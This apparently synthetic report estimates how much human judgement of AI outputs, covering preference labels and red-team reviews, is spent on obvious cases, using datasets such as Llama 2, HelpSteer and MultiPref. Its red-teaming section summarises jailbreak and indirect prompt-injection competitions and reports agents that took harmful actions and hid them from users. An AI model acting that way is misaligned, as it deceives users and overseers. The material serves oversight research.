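# How much human oversight of AI is spent on judgements whose answer is obvious

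## What human judgements of AI are for, and when an answer counts as obvious

Companies that build large language models pay people to judge what the models write. They use these judgements to train the models, look for dangerous behaviour, and measure how good the models are. The oversight budget is the paid human time spent on this work. The judgements it pays for range from ones nobody could have guessed to ones a bystander could have given in advance.

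People judge AI in three main ways. In a preference comparison, a person reads two AI responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In a red-team review, a person reads a transcript in which someone has tried to provoke harmful output, and decides whether the model's replies broke the safety rules. Evaluation items are the questions and tasks in a test of a model. People write them, check that the answer key is right, and grade responses where no key exists.

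Meta's work on Llama 2, a family of chat models from 2023, shows how many human judgements one project can involve. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1.4 million preference comparisons made under Meta's guidelines. It also reports a safety test in which human raters read responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, some of them several turns long, and marked the violations. This test was both red-team review and evaluation, two forms of judgement that can overlap. Much of the public evidence on evaluation comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where any user can submit a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for one. The voters are site users, not paid staff, but they make the same kind of judgement, and the project has released many of the votes.

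### From one comparison to a reward model

At Meta, an annotator began a comparison by writing a prompt. Two variants of the model then each produced a response, using different randomness settings so that the responses would differ. The annotator had to choose one and rate how much better it was (the preference strength): significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

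The choice then became training data for a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical rule for ranking players from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose it gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person would choose A about 82 times in 100. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores only slightly. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.70, and training makes a much larger change, raising B's score and lowering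 A's.

Touvron and colleagues also used the strength rating to set a margin, which they subtracted from the score difference inside the formula. The margin was large for pairs that the annotator had called very different and small for similar pairs. With a margin of 1 in the example above, the loss for choosing A rises from 0.20 to 0.47, so training has to push the two scores further apart before the loss becomes small.

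Once trained, the reward model replaces the annotators in scoring responses. In one of its two methods, Meta had the chat model generate several responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and trained the chat model on the best. This training changes how the chat model writes, and a reward model trained only on the older style soon becomes less accurate. Meta therefore collected new comparisons in weekly batches, which is one reason the spending on human judgement recurs.

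Chatbot Arena uses the same formula with one score per model instead of one per response. A vote for one side counts as two wins, and a tie counts as one win and one loss.

### Four ways to measure obviousness

Here, a comparison is obvious if an observer could predict its winner with near certainty before asking a person. The threshold for near certainty is a matter of choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 95% certainty requires a score difference of about 2.9, and 99% requires about 4.6. Researchers have four ways of identifying obvious comparisons, and each can classify a comparison as obvious when another does not.

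The simplest test is whether several people agree. Two public datasets allow this, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair as high-agreement when no annotator rejected the majority's choice. But people can agree because they made the same mistake. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 paid participants read pairs of responses through a blurred screen that cleared only under the mouse cursor. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and those who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed (58% of the words against 57%). If an answer about a medicine is clear and sensible for three paragraphs but gives ten times the right dose in the fourth, three annotators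 who stop after the third will all choose it. Their label will be wrong even though it is unanimous and quite possibly predictable.

Obviousness can also be measured with only one annotator, by whether they report a strong preference. This shows how sure that person was, but it can be a poor guide to what another would have chosen. Zhang and colleagues found annotators who significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

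The third measure, whether a model can predict the label in advance, comes closest to the definition and roughly tracks reported strength. Touvron and colleagues tested their two reward models on comparisons held back from training and sorted the results by the annotator's rating.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model, correct on helpfulness comparisons | Safety model, correct on safety comparisons |
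|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Even where annotators saw a large difference in helpfulness, the model got about one label in five wrong. These models date from 2023, and a stronger predictor would probably get more of the same labels right. The share of comparisons measured as obvious this way therefore depends on the predictor as well as the data.

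A model can also be confident without cause. Zhang and colleagues ran Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong public reward model of its time, on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On average, it gave its favoured response a 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where people agreed on a winner. Worse, a model can apply the wrong standard throughout. When Touvron and colleagues tested SteamSHP-XL, an outside reward model built to predict helpfulness, on Anthropic's comparisons of harmlessness, it picked the human choice only 34% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. Because errors like these come from a mistaken rule rather than doubt, there is little reason to expect a wide gap in scores to rule them out.

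People are also sometimes unpredictable where a reader would expect them to be predictable. In one pair from de Langis and colleagues' dataset, both responses answer a request for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other drifts into a remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, and the annotator shown in their example chose that response.

The last measure counts a label as obvious, or at least unnecessary, if removing it changes no result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, built a test of this kind for leaderboards. Trying every subset of votes would take far too long, so they estimate how much each vote moves the gap between two models, drop the most influential few, and refit the whole ranking to see whether the order has changed. On one Chatbot Arena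 dataset, dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. The test can miss fragile rankings, but the reversals it reports are certain, because the refit is exact.

In a Bradley–Terry fit, the effect of removing a single vote depends on the difference between its outcome and the probability that the fit gave to that outcome. If a favourite has a 95% chance of winning, the difference is 0.05 when it wins and 0.95, nineteen times as large, when it loses. Votes between a strong model and a weak one are among the easiest to predict, but the rare ones that the weak model wins are among the most influential. Huang and colleagues also found that the responses behind the influential votes looked similar in content, so a choice that mattered little to the user who made it could decide which model ranked first.

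The removal test has another limit. In a set of a million comparisons, removing almost any single label, even a difficult one, has no consequence because there are so many others. The test detects whether a label is redundant for a particular result, such as first place on a leaderboard. A label that doesn't affect that result may still be useful for training a reward model.

### Why low agreement is not enough

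Comparisons can be non-obvious for different reasons, which call for different treatment. In a near-tie, the two responses are almost equally good, so it matters little which one is chosen. In a contested comparison, careful people disagree because their tastes or values differ. A hard-to-check comparison has a right answer, but finding it takes expertise or time.

The pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected include examples. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. The comparison is contested because the better response depends on how much the reader wants to read. In another contested pair, one response lists acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically and the other rejects the idea. A third prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory, and a response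 confidently offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which is a method for finding prime numbers. The error is obvious only to an annotator who knows the mathematics, because the answer is fluent and names a famous algorithm.

All of these can produce the same split vote. Four annotators may divide two against two because they were in effect guessing at random, because two of them like long answers, or because only two of them spotted the error. One cannot tell which from the vote count. A unanimous vote also does not prove that the answer was obvious. If annotators must choose and pick at random, three of them will all agree one time in four, and four of them one time in eight. Any dataset with many near-ties will therefore contain some with unanimous votes, which look like obvious comparisons.

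The strength of ratings helps to separate near-ties, which should draw weak ratings, from contested comparisons, which should draw strong ratings in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to set aside pairs on which everyone had reported a tie or only a slight preference. They then read samples of the remaining disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and vague prompts in about a fifth of both. Factual mistakes and other errors played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than careless work. The exact percentages are less certain than the broad pattern, because the samples were small (50 pairs from each dataset were used to check the categories) and the researchers agreed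 only moderately on the causes.

Hard-to-check comparisons need a different test, since an annotator who has missed an error may report a strong preference. The natural test is to give the pair to an expert, or to allow more time, and see whether opinions converge. There is no reason to expect opinions to converge on contested comparisons.

Reading behaviour gives weaker clues. In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, annotators who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and switched more often between the two responses. But annotators who agreed more often went back to passages they had already read. The researchers list differing opinions, low confidence and poor work as possible sources of disagreement, and slow reading is compatible with more than one of these.

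Models do not yet, by default, reliably predict which comparisons people will disagree on. An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades responses in place of a person. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people were divided and in 73.1% of those on which they agreed, so whether it named a winner gave almost no indication of whether people would agree. Standard reward models, which give each response a single score, did slightly worse than chance at picking out strongly disputed pairs when the researchers treated a small difference in scores as a sign of dispute. Reward models that predict a spread of opinions did modestly better than chance.

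### Labels, hours and whole budgets

Suppose that 60 of every 100 comparisons are obvious and take 30 seconds each, while the other 40 take two minutes each. The obvious ones make up 60% of the labels but take 30 of the 110 minutes, or 27% of the time. The gap between the two shares depends on how much faster people judge obvious pairs. Judging times can vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a reward-model dataset was made, reports that a single pair took between ten seconds and five minutes. But annotators have to read the responses before they can tell that the choice is easy, which limits how quickly they can judge even an obvious pair. If easy and hard pairs differed only by the 7% difference in reading speed between agreement and disagreement in the mouse-tracking experiment, 60% of the labels would take 58% of the time.

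The cost of human judgements may depend on how many there are or on how long they take. De Langis and colleagues paid each participant a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so an easy pair earned as much as a hard one. Under hourly pay, slower judgements cost more. Counting a budget in labels assumes that each label costs the same. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) drops that assumption when it compares demonstrations, which tend to be expensive, with cheaper preference pairs. Meta's comparisons averaged about 800 tokens (word fragments), against about 250 in Anthropic's public helpfulness data, so each Meta label involved much more reading.

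No AI laboratory appears to have published its total oversight budget, let alone the share spent on obvious judgements. Touvron and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the costs of this stage of training are often not transparent. The available figures measure other things. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report that Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI companies, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, but this is one vendor's income from many customers. TechSpot puts OpenAI's research and development spending for 2025 at $19.18 billion, which is a total for one laboratory but includes far more than human judgement. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, cite the 2024 revenue of another vendor,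 Scale AI, which was about $870 million. Such revenue can come from writing examples and building tasks as well as from judging responses. Researchers outside the laboratories have so little data that *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026) still bases its estimate of what human labels cost on a figure of "at least $60K" from a 2022 paper.

The share of obvious work must therefore be inferred from released datasets, which have usually been cleaned in some way. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which makes the work look easier than it was. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref were both first released with only the combined verdict on each pair, so outsiders could not see who had dissented until Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations. De Langis and colleagues removed the longest items and pairs of trivially short responses from their sample, which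 probably cut some hard cases and some easy ones. Meta excluded every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that people would prefer the safer response. Because the researchers had decided beforehand that the answer was obvious, the safe response wins in every pair in that dataset with one safe and one unsafe response.

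## How many preference labels are obvious

Where public data allow an estimate, about 15% to 21% of preference labels are obvious by strict measures. By looser measures, the share could be more than half. These figures come from Meta's comparisons for Llama 2, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and MultiPref. Nobody built these datasets to measure obviousness, and their makers often published averages without the underlying counts, so several of the shares below are bounds calculated from those averages.

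### A ceiling from Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues did not report how many comparisons received each strength rating, but they did report that Meta's safety reward model was 64.5% accurate on the whole test set. That figure is low enough, compared with the model's accuracy on each rating, to limit how many comparisons could have received strong ratings.

Let s be the share of comparisons rated significantly better, on which the model was right 94.3% of the time. Its accuracy on every other rating was at least 55.3%, so the overall accuracy must be at least as high as a mixture of the strongest and weakest ratings would give:

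64.5 ≥ 94.3s + 55.3(1 − s)

s ≤ (64.5 − 55.3) / (94.3 − 55.3) ≈ 24%

For helpfulness, the accuracies were 80.7% and 54.7% at the two ends and 63.2% overall, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of 33%. This assumes that the overall accuracy counts every comparison equally. That appears to be true, because a plain average of the four safety figures would be 72.9%. Meta also tested each reward model on the other's test set, and the results give almost the same ceilings, 23% and 32%.

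Both ceilings assume that annotators never used the two middle ratings, so the real shares were lower. If annotators had rated 15% of the safety pairs "better" and 30% "slightly better", for example, an overall accuracy of 64.5% would mean that only 7.5% were rated "significantly better" and almost half had the weakest rating.

Meta's safety annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, so the share of obvious comparisons can be estimated directly. In 18% of the comparisons, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. In 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The model picked the human choice in 94.3% of the mixed pairs, but in only 59.9% of the pairs with two unsafe responses and 56.9% of those with two safe ones. Most of its advantage over chance came from the mixed pairs, and it did only a little better than chance on the rest. The best single estimate of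 the obvious share in this dataset is therefore 18%, although Meta had removed every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

The overall accuracy also limits how many comparisons the model could have predicted with near certainty, whatever strength of preference the annotators reported. If the model was right 95% of the time on the obvious comparisons and no worse than chance on the others, the obvious ones made up at most (64.5 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 32%, of the safety set. For helpfulness the limit is 29%. A reward model from 2026 would probably raise both limits, but no model can predict random choices, and annotators had to choose even when they saw no difference. GPT-4, which Meta tried for comparison, got only 58.1% of the safety choices and 58.6% of the helpfulness choices right.

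Touvron and colleagues found that over Meta's 14 weekly batches of comparisons, the share rated "significantly better" fell while the share rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply. They explain that the later batches compared responses from better chat models, so annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. Part of the change may have come from the prompts. Meta asked annotators to start with simple requests and move on to complex ones, and the average length of a comparison grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last.

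Because of this trend, the ceilings of 24% and 33% are higher than they would be for the full dataset. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, but the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The first seven batches therefore supplied about half of the test set but only 20% of the data. Strong ratings were more common in those early batches, so they make up a larger share of the test set than of the full dataset. Meta collected most of its labels when obvious pairs were scarcest, even though it held that accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the chat model.

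### Strength ratings in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

NVIDIA's two preference datasets use the same scale, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Ratings of −2 and 2 mean better, and −1 and 1 mean slightly better. Annotators could declare both responses invalid, but unlike voters on Chatbot Arena they could not declare a draw. If they thought two responses were tied, the instructions told them to slightly prefer the shorter one. This rule makes some near-ties predictable from length rather than quality.

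Three to five people rated each pair, so an obvious pair took three to five labels. The published rating is the average of the three ratings closest to each other, rounded to a whole number. It can be zero when two people slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives enough figures to reconstruct the distribution of its ratings. The average rating was zero in 22% of the pairs and a slight preference in another 33.3%, which leaves 44.8% for better and much better together. That remainder can be divided using the standard deviation, 1.72. Because the mean is close to zero, the average squared rating is nearly the square of the standard deviation, about 2.96. The squared rating is 1 for a slight preference, 4 for better and 9 for much better, so the split that fits is about 28% better and 17% much better.

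Those shares exclude the 10% of tasks that the researchers dropped because even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart. With those tasks included, "much better" accounts for about 15% of the total, and "better" and "much better" together account for 40%.

Slight preferences also seem to have been easier to sway. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and slight preferences account for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point difference. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or that people favoured the response they read last.

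*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset more than four times as large, with 40,476 pairs. The responses came from 17 models, including one with 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. The prompts came from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. ShareGPT ends in April 2023, and WildChat ends a year later. Preferences were stronger than in HelpSteer2, except in the multilingual part.

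| Subset | Pairs | Annotation vendor | Prompts from | Ratings peak near | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.04 |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 4,918 | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.06 |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | −2 and 2 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.70 |
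| HelpSteer2-Preference, for comparison | 9,125 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.72 |

The researchers guess that the two vendors trained their annotators differently. Scale AI might have encouraged strong judgements, explicitly or implicitly, while Translated's annotators hedged more. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were simpler, because early users of ChatGPT expected less of it, and that simple prompts leave less room for one model to outperform another.

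Neither explanation fits every row of the table. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, whose ratings cluster around zero. The Code prompts came from ShareGPT, like the multilingual ones, but their ratings were strong. Whatever the cause, two datasets can have different shares of strong ratings even if their comparisons are equally obvious.

The published figures for HelpSteer3 give only loose limits on how many pairs have a strong preference. According to record counts in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), about 6% of the pairs have an average rating of zero. The standard deviation for the whole dataset is 1.95, so the average squared rating is about 3.80. An average that high requires at least 36% of the pairs to be rated "better" or "much better", and allows no more than 36% to be rated "much better".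 The two limits coincide because both are reached when every pair that isn't tied has a rating of either 1 or 3, ignoring the sign.

### An audit with near-perfect agreement

Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether strong ratings from some annotators predict another's choice. They took 2,467 HelpSteer3 pairs, hid one annotator's rating at a time, and kept the 7,165 cases in which the remaining annotators all favoured the same response. The hidden rating favoured that response too in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where the others' ratings averaged 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases where the average was higher.

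The perfect score over 3,929 votes is not evidence that these comparisons were obvious, because NVIDIA's cleaning rules guarantee it. For each pair, the release keeps only the three ratings that agree most, and it leaves the pair out if those three span more than two points. If the three ratings were 2, 2 and −1, where −1 is the mildest disagreement the scale allows, they would span three points and the pair would be left out. A dissenting vote has this effect whenever the other two ratings average more than 1.5, because at least one of them must be a 2 or a 3. The only disagreement about the winner that can remain in the dataset is two slight preferences for one response and one slight preference for the other.

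The audit's counts confirm this. A unanimous pair supplies three hidden votes, but a pair split two to one supplies only the dissenter's, because hiding either of the other ratings leaves two people who disagree. For 2,467 pairs to yield 7,165 votes, 2,349 must have been unanimous and 118 split. A rate of 96.35% over 3,236 votes leaves 118 mismatches, one for each split pair.

Khorasani and colleagues warn that their result depends on the other annotators having agreed and does not imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. The result supports their narrower claim that strength ratings carry information, but only within data from which NVIDIA had already removed the cases that could contradict that claim.

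Dropping outlying ratings inflates agreement on weak preferences too. If annotators see no difference between two responses and record a slight preference at random, three of them will all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and the cleaning then drops any dissenter. With five, at least three must agree, so the pair always looks unanimous after cleaning.

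HelpSteer2 shows how large the effect is with real annotators. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement on the raw ratings was 0.489, which is usually considered moderate. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three closest ratings and dropped the widely split pairs, and to 0.878 when they also dropped the pairs with an average of zero. HelpSteer3's published figure of 0.890 also describes cleaned ratings.

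### Pairs on which people disagree

Zhang and colleagues used the annotations from before this kind of cleaning and found much less agreement. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

If an obvious comparison is one on which people do not diverge, at most 61% of MultiPref and 76% of HelpSteer2 can be obvious. Both limits are loose, since the pairs without divergence include ties and mild disagreements. The HelpSteer2 limit is probably also too high because of how the researchers inferred each person's preference. They compared the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores that the person had given the two responses separately, and counted equal scores as a tie. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked annotators to compare the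 responses directly, a consistent preference emerged in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Some disagreements may therefore not have shown up in the scores.

Most of the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified would remain however carefully people worked. Apart from length and vague prompts, the common causes were formatting (20% of the diverging MultiPref pairs they examined and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs), aesthetic taste (14% and 22%) and how technical the answer should be (10% in both). One prompt asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both models wrote a plausible imitation, and no fact about cooking or poetry settles which is better. More care or expertise could resolve some of the disagreements over errors.

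In MultiPref, both responses were refusals in 20% of the diverging cases, while one response complied and the other refused in 5%. People can disagree strongly about which refusal is better when one lectures the user and the other declines briefly. A simple rule would be unlikely to predict this disagreement, because two refusals might look like a near-tie. The HelpSteer2 sample had no diverging pairs of refusals. The difference may arise because MultiPref draws some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which people were trying to provoke harmful responses.

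A program can detect some of these causes before anyone compares the responses, such as when one response is seven times as long as the other or only one is a list. Such a difference makes the responses easy to tell apart, but it also makes the winner harder to predict if some readers want detail and others want brevity.

### Experts and crowd workers

The choice of annotators also affects which comparisons look obvious. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two experts who had passed a screening annotated each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the groups on 10,461 pairs and found that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

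The experts agreed among themselves, and so did the crowd workers, on 2,885 pairs, or 27.6% of the total. The two groups still gave different labels to 23.6% of those pairs, counting a tie as a separate label, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. Anyone who had asked only one group would have seen a unanimous vote on these pairs. Some were probably near-ties, because two people who choose at random between two responses agree half the time.

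Jha found a similar rate of reversal in the human votes for MT-Bench, a chatbot test. In 246 cases where the benchmark's authors agreed among themselves and a group of recruited experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. He considers 9.2% a floor for MultiPref because the pairs on which each group agreed are the easier ones. Including every pair requires a rule for assigning a preference to a group whose two members disagree, and the reversal rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule.

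These counts also give the strictest measure of agreement in MultiPref. All four annotators gave the same label in 76.4% of the 2,885 pairs, and these unanimous pairs make up 21% of the whole dataset. The 21% includes unanimous ties and some agreement by chance, which are not obvious wins. It excludes pairs in which three annotators chose the same response and the fourth called a tie, although many of those winners may have been easy to predict.

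In the MultiPref dataset, experts and crowd workers were no more likely to agree when the two models behind the responses differed widely in quality. Jha sorted the pairs into three groups by that difference. Experts and crowd workers gave different majority labels in 48.1% of the pairs from closely matched models, 50.3% of those in the middle and 51.4% of those from the most unequal models. The correlation between the difference in quality and disagreement was 0.03, so a buyer of labels could not have used that difference to pick out comparisons to skip.

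This does not rule out an effect when the gap between models is larger. MultiPref covers only six models, and the best and worst are about 20 percentage points apart in win rate. HelpSteer3 pairs some models that are probably much further apart. The MultiPref comparison is also noisy, because about half the pairs needed a rule to determine the experts' preference.

### A range for each dataset

The table converts these results into shares of comparisons. Where it gives a range, the lower figure uses the stricter measure of obviousness. HelpSteer2 appears twice because its annotators both compared the responses and scored them separately.

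| Dataset | Obvious share | Measure of obviousness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, safety | 18% to 32% | Lower: only the preferred response was safe. Upper: the most that Meta's reward model could have predicted with 95% accuracy. |
| Llama 2, helpfulness | At most 29% | The most that Meta's reward model could have predicted with 95% accuracy. |
| HelpSteer2, direct comparisons | 15% to 40% | Lower: rated much better. Upper: rated better or much better. Both count the tasks dropped in cleaning. |
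| HelpSteer2, separate scores | At most 76% | Preferences did not diverge. |
| HelpSteer3 | At most 36% | Rated much better, among pairs that survived cleaning. |
| MultiPref | 21% to 61% | Lower: all four annotators gave the same label. Upper: preferences did not diverge. |

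## How many red-team reviews are obvious

Most attempts to make a recent model misbehave fail, and most of the failures are easy to recognise. In the one experiment whose results can be divided into three groups, about 88% of responses were clear failures of the attack, 1% were clear successes and 11% needed judgement. Those shares depend on the model, the method of attack and the definition of success. In Anthropic's large red-teaming exercise in 2022, reviewers probably disagreed on about three transcripts in ten.

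### What a reviewer decides

In a red-team attempt, a tester exchanges one or more messages with a model to try to get it to do something harmful. A reviewer then reads the transcript and decides whether the model did what the tester wanted and, in many schemes, how serious the result was. The reviewer may be the tester or another person, but is often a program or an LLM judge.

The verdict on a red-team attack depends on how the reviewer defines success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Some evaluators count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, while others count only text that could plausibly hurt somebody. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds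 that it is false. This is plainly a success under the looser rule and a failure under the stricter one, so two reviewers could each find the case obvious and still give opposite answers.

### Anthropic's attempts of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 red-team attacks by 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic's early models. After each conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). About 35% of attacks counted as successes. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4, which suggests that most of the verdicts were easy.

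Other people found the transcripts harder to judge. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.32 for the three reviewers and the original tester. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester.

The last figure gives a rough estimate of how often all three reviewers agreed. If they called 35% of attempts successful, two of them would agree by chance 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.55 means that they covered 55% of the distance from there to perfect agreement, which puts the actual rate at about 79.5%. When three people vote yes or no and split, one of the three possible pairs still agrees. The unanimous share u therefore satisfies

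u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.795, so u ≈ 69%.

Ganguli and colleagues did not report the reviewers' own success rate, but any rate from 20% to 50% gives a unanimous share between 66% and 78%. The share of obvious verdicts must be lower, because reviewers sometimes agreed by chance.

Some answers were hard to check without expertise. Some workers asked about weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure those workers knew enough to tell whether an answer was dangerous. In these cases, a confident rating of 4 may mean only that the answer sounded dangerous.

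### Competitions since 2023

Public competitions have produced far more attempts, and they show how many drop out before anyone judges them. The 2023 figures come from *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the organisers' slides for an event at the DEF CON hacker convention. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cover two contests on an online platform run by the company Gray Swan.

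| Competition | Attempts | Submitted for judging | Successful | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 17,469 | 6,384 | 2,702 | 15.5% |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | About 1.8 million | Not given separately | Over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | 271,588 | 67,634 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

In the 2026 contest, participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to request a verdict, and they didn't request one for 75% of their attempts. Most of these were probably obvious failures, because the prize money gave participants a reason to submit anything that might have worked. The organisers paid nobody to review these attempts, but the participants had in effect already reviewed them. Another 22% of attempts went to judging and failed.

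The judging was also largely automatic. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the AI agent had taken the harmful action, and an LLM judge to score whether its final reply hid this from the user. The program found the harmful action in about 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and in 1% to 3% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these successful attempts, the LLM judge found that the reply hid the action in 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. The program alone therefore settled the great majority of attempts, and the outcomes of the rest were hard to predict.

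In the 2025 contest, automatic judges ruled first, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute handled appeals that needed detailed review. People therefore saw a selection of disputed cases, and the difficulty of those cases is weak evidence about the other 1.8 million cases. Human review can also involve much more than reading one transcript. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a participant's account of the 2024 event, describes adjudicators who sent back advice on improving a report. In the hardest tier, each report had to be based on hundreds of samples.

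Review time per transcript appears to be unpublished for all these exercises. The nearest figure is from 2022, when Anthropic's crowdworkers could complete at least ten conversations an hour, which is at most six minutes each, including the time spent on the attack.

### Repeated attempts

Many attempts resemble earlier ones. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers repeatedly filled in the same template with different words. This paid well because Anthropic paid per set of five conversations. About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario before counting, but near-copies remained, including a group of 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly and worked in 21 scenarios. Neither team estimated the share of attempts that were near-copies.

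The result of a repeated attack isn't always obvious. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A reviewer may recognise the attack at once but still has to read the new response to know whether it worked.

Organisers can set rules that limit repetition. Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a 2026 bug bounty in which each tester could submit at most one successful attack per scenario against each model.

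### Plain failures, plain successes and the rest

Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic evaluators, ranging from a search for refusal phrases to LLM judges, on 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. The evaluators all rejected 918 responses as failures and accepted 10 as successes, but disagreed on the other 112. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found 48 successes, 39 of them among the 112 the evaluators disagreed on.

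The 918 responses that all eight evaluators rejected look reliably classified. One evaluator missed only three of the 48 successes, so at most three can be among the 918. The cases that split the evaluators were much less predictable, with 39 successes and 73 failures.

These proportions come from one method of attack, which rarely worked. The evaluators judged most responses to a second method successful, so obvious successes would have been much more common with it. The labels also reflect one person's judgement. That person noted that an annotator who can program can tell whether a code snippet would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

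Safeguards around a model also change how often attacks succeed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports an attack that succeeded 74% of the time against a weakly protected model, but only 3% of the time after a second model was added to screen prompts and responses.

The pass mark matters too. When Wan and colleagues raised the pass mark from 3 to 5 on one judge's five-point scale, the success rate for the same scored responses fell from 4.6% to 1.3%. Whether a response that scores 3 or 4 counts as a success is obvious only once someone has set the pass mark.

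### Reviewer agreement in recent work

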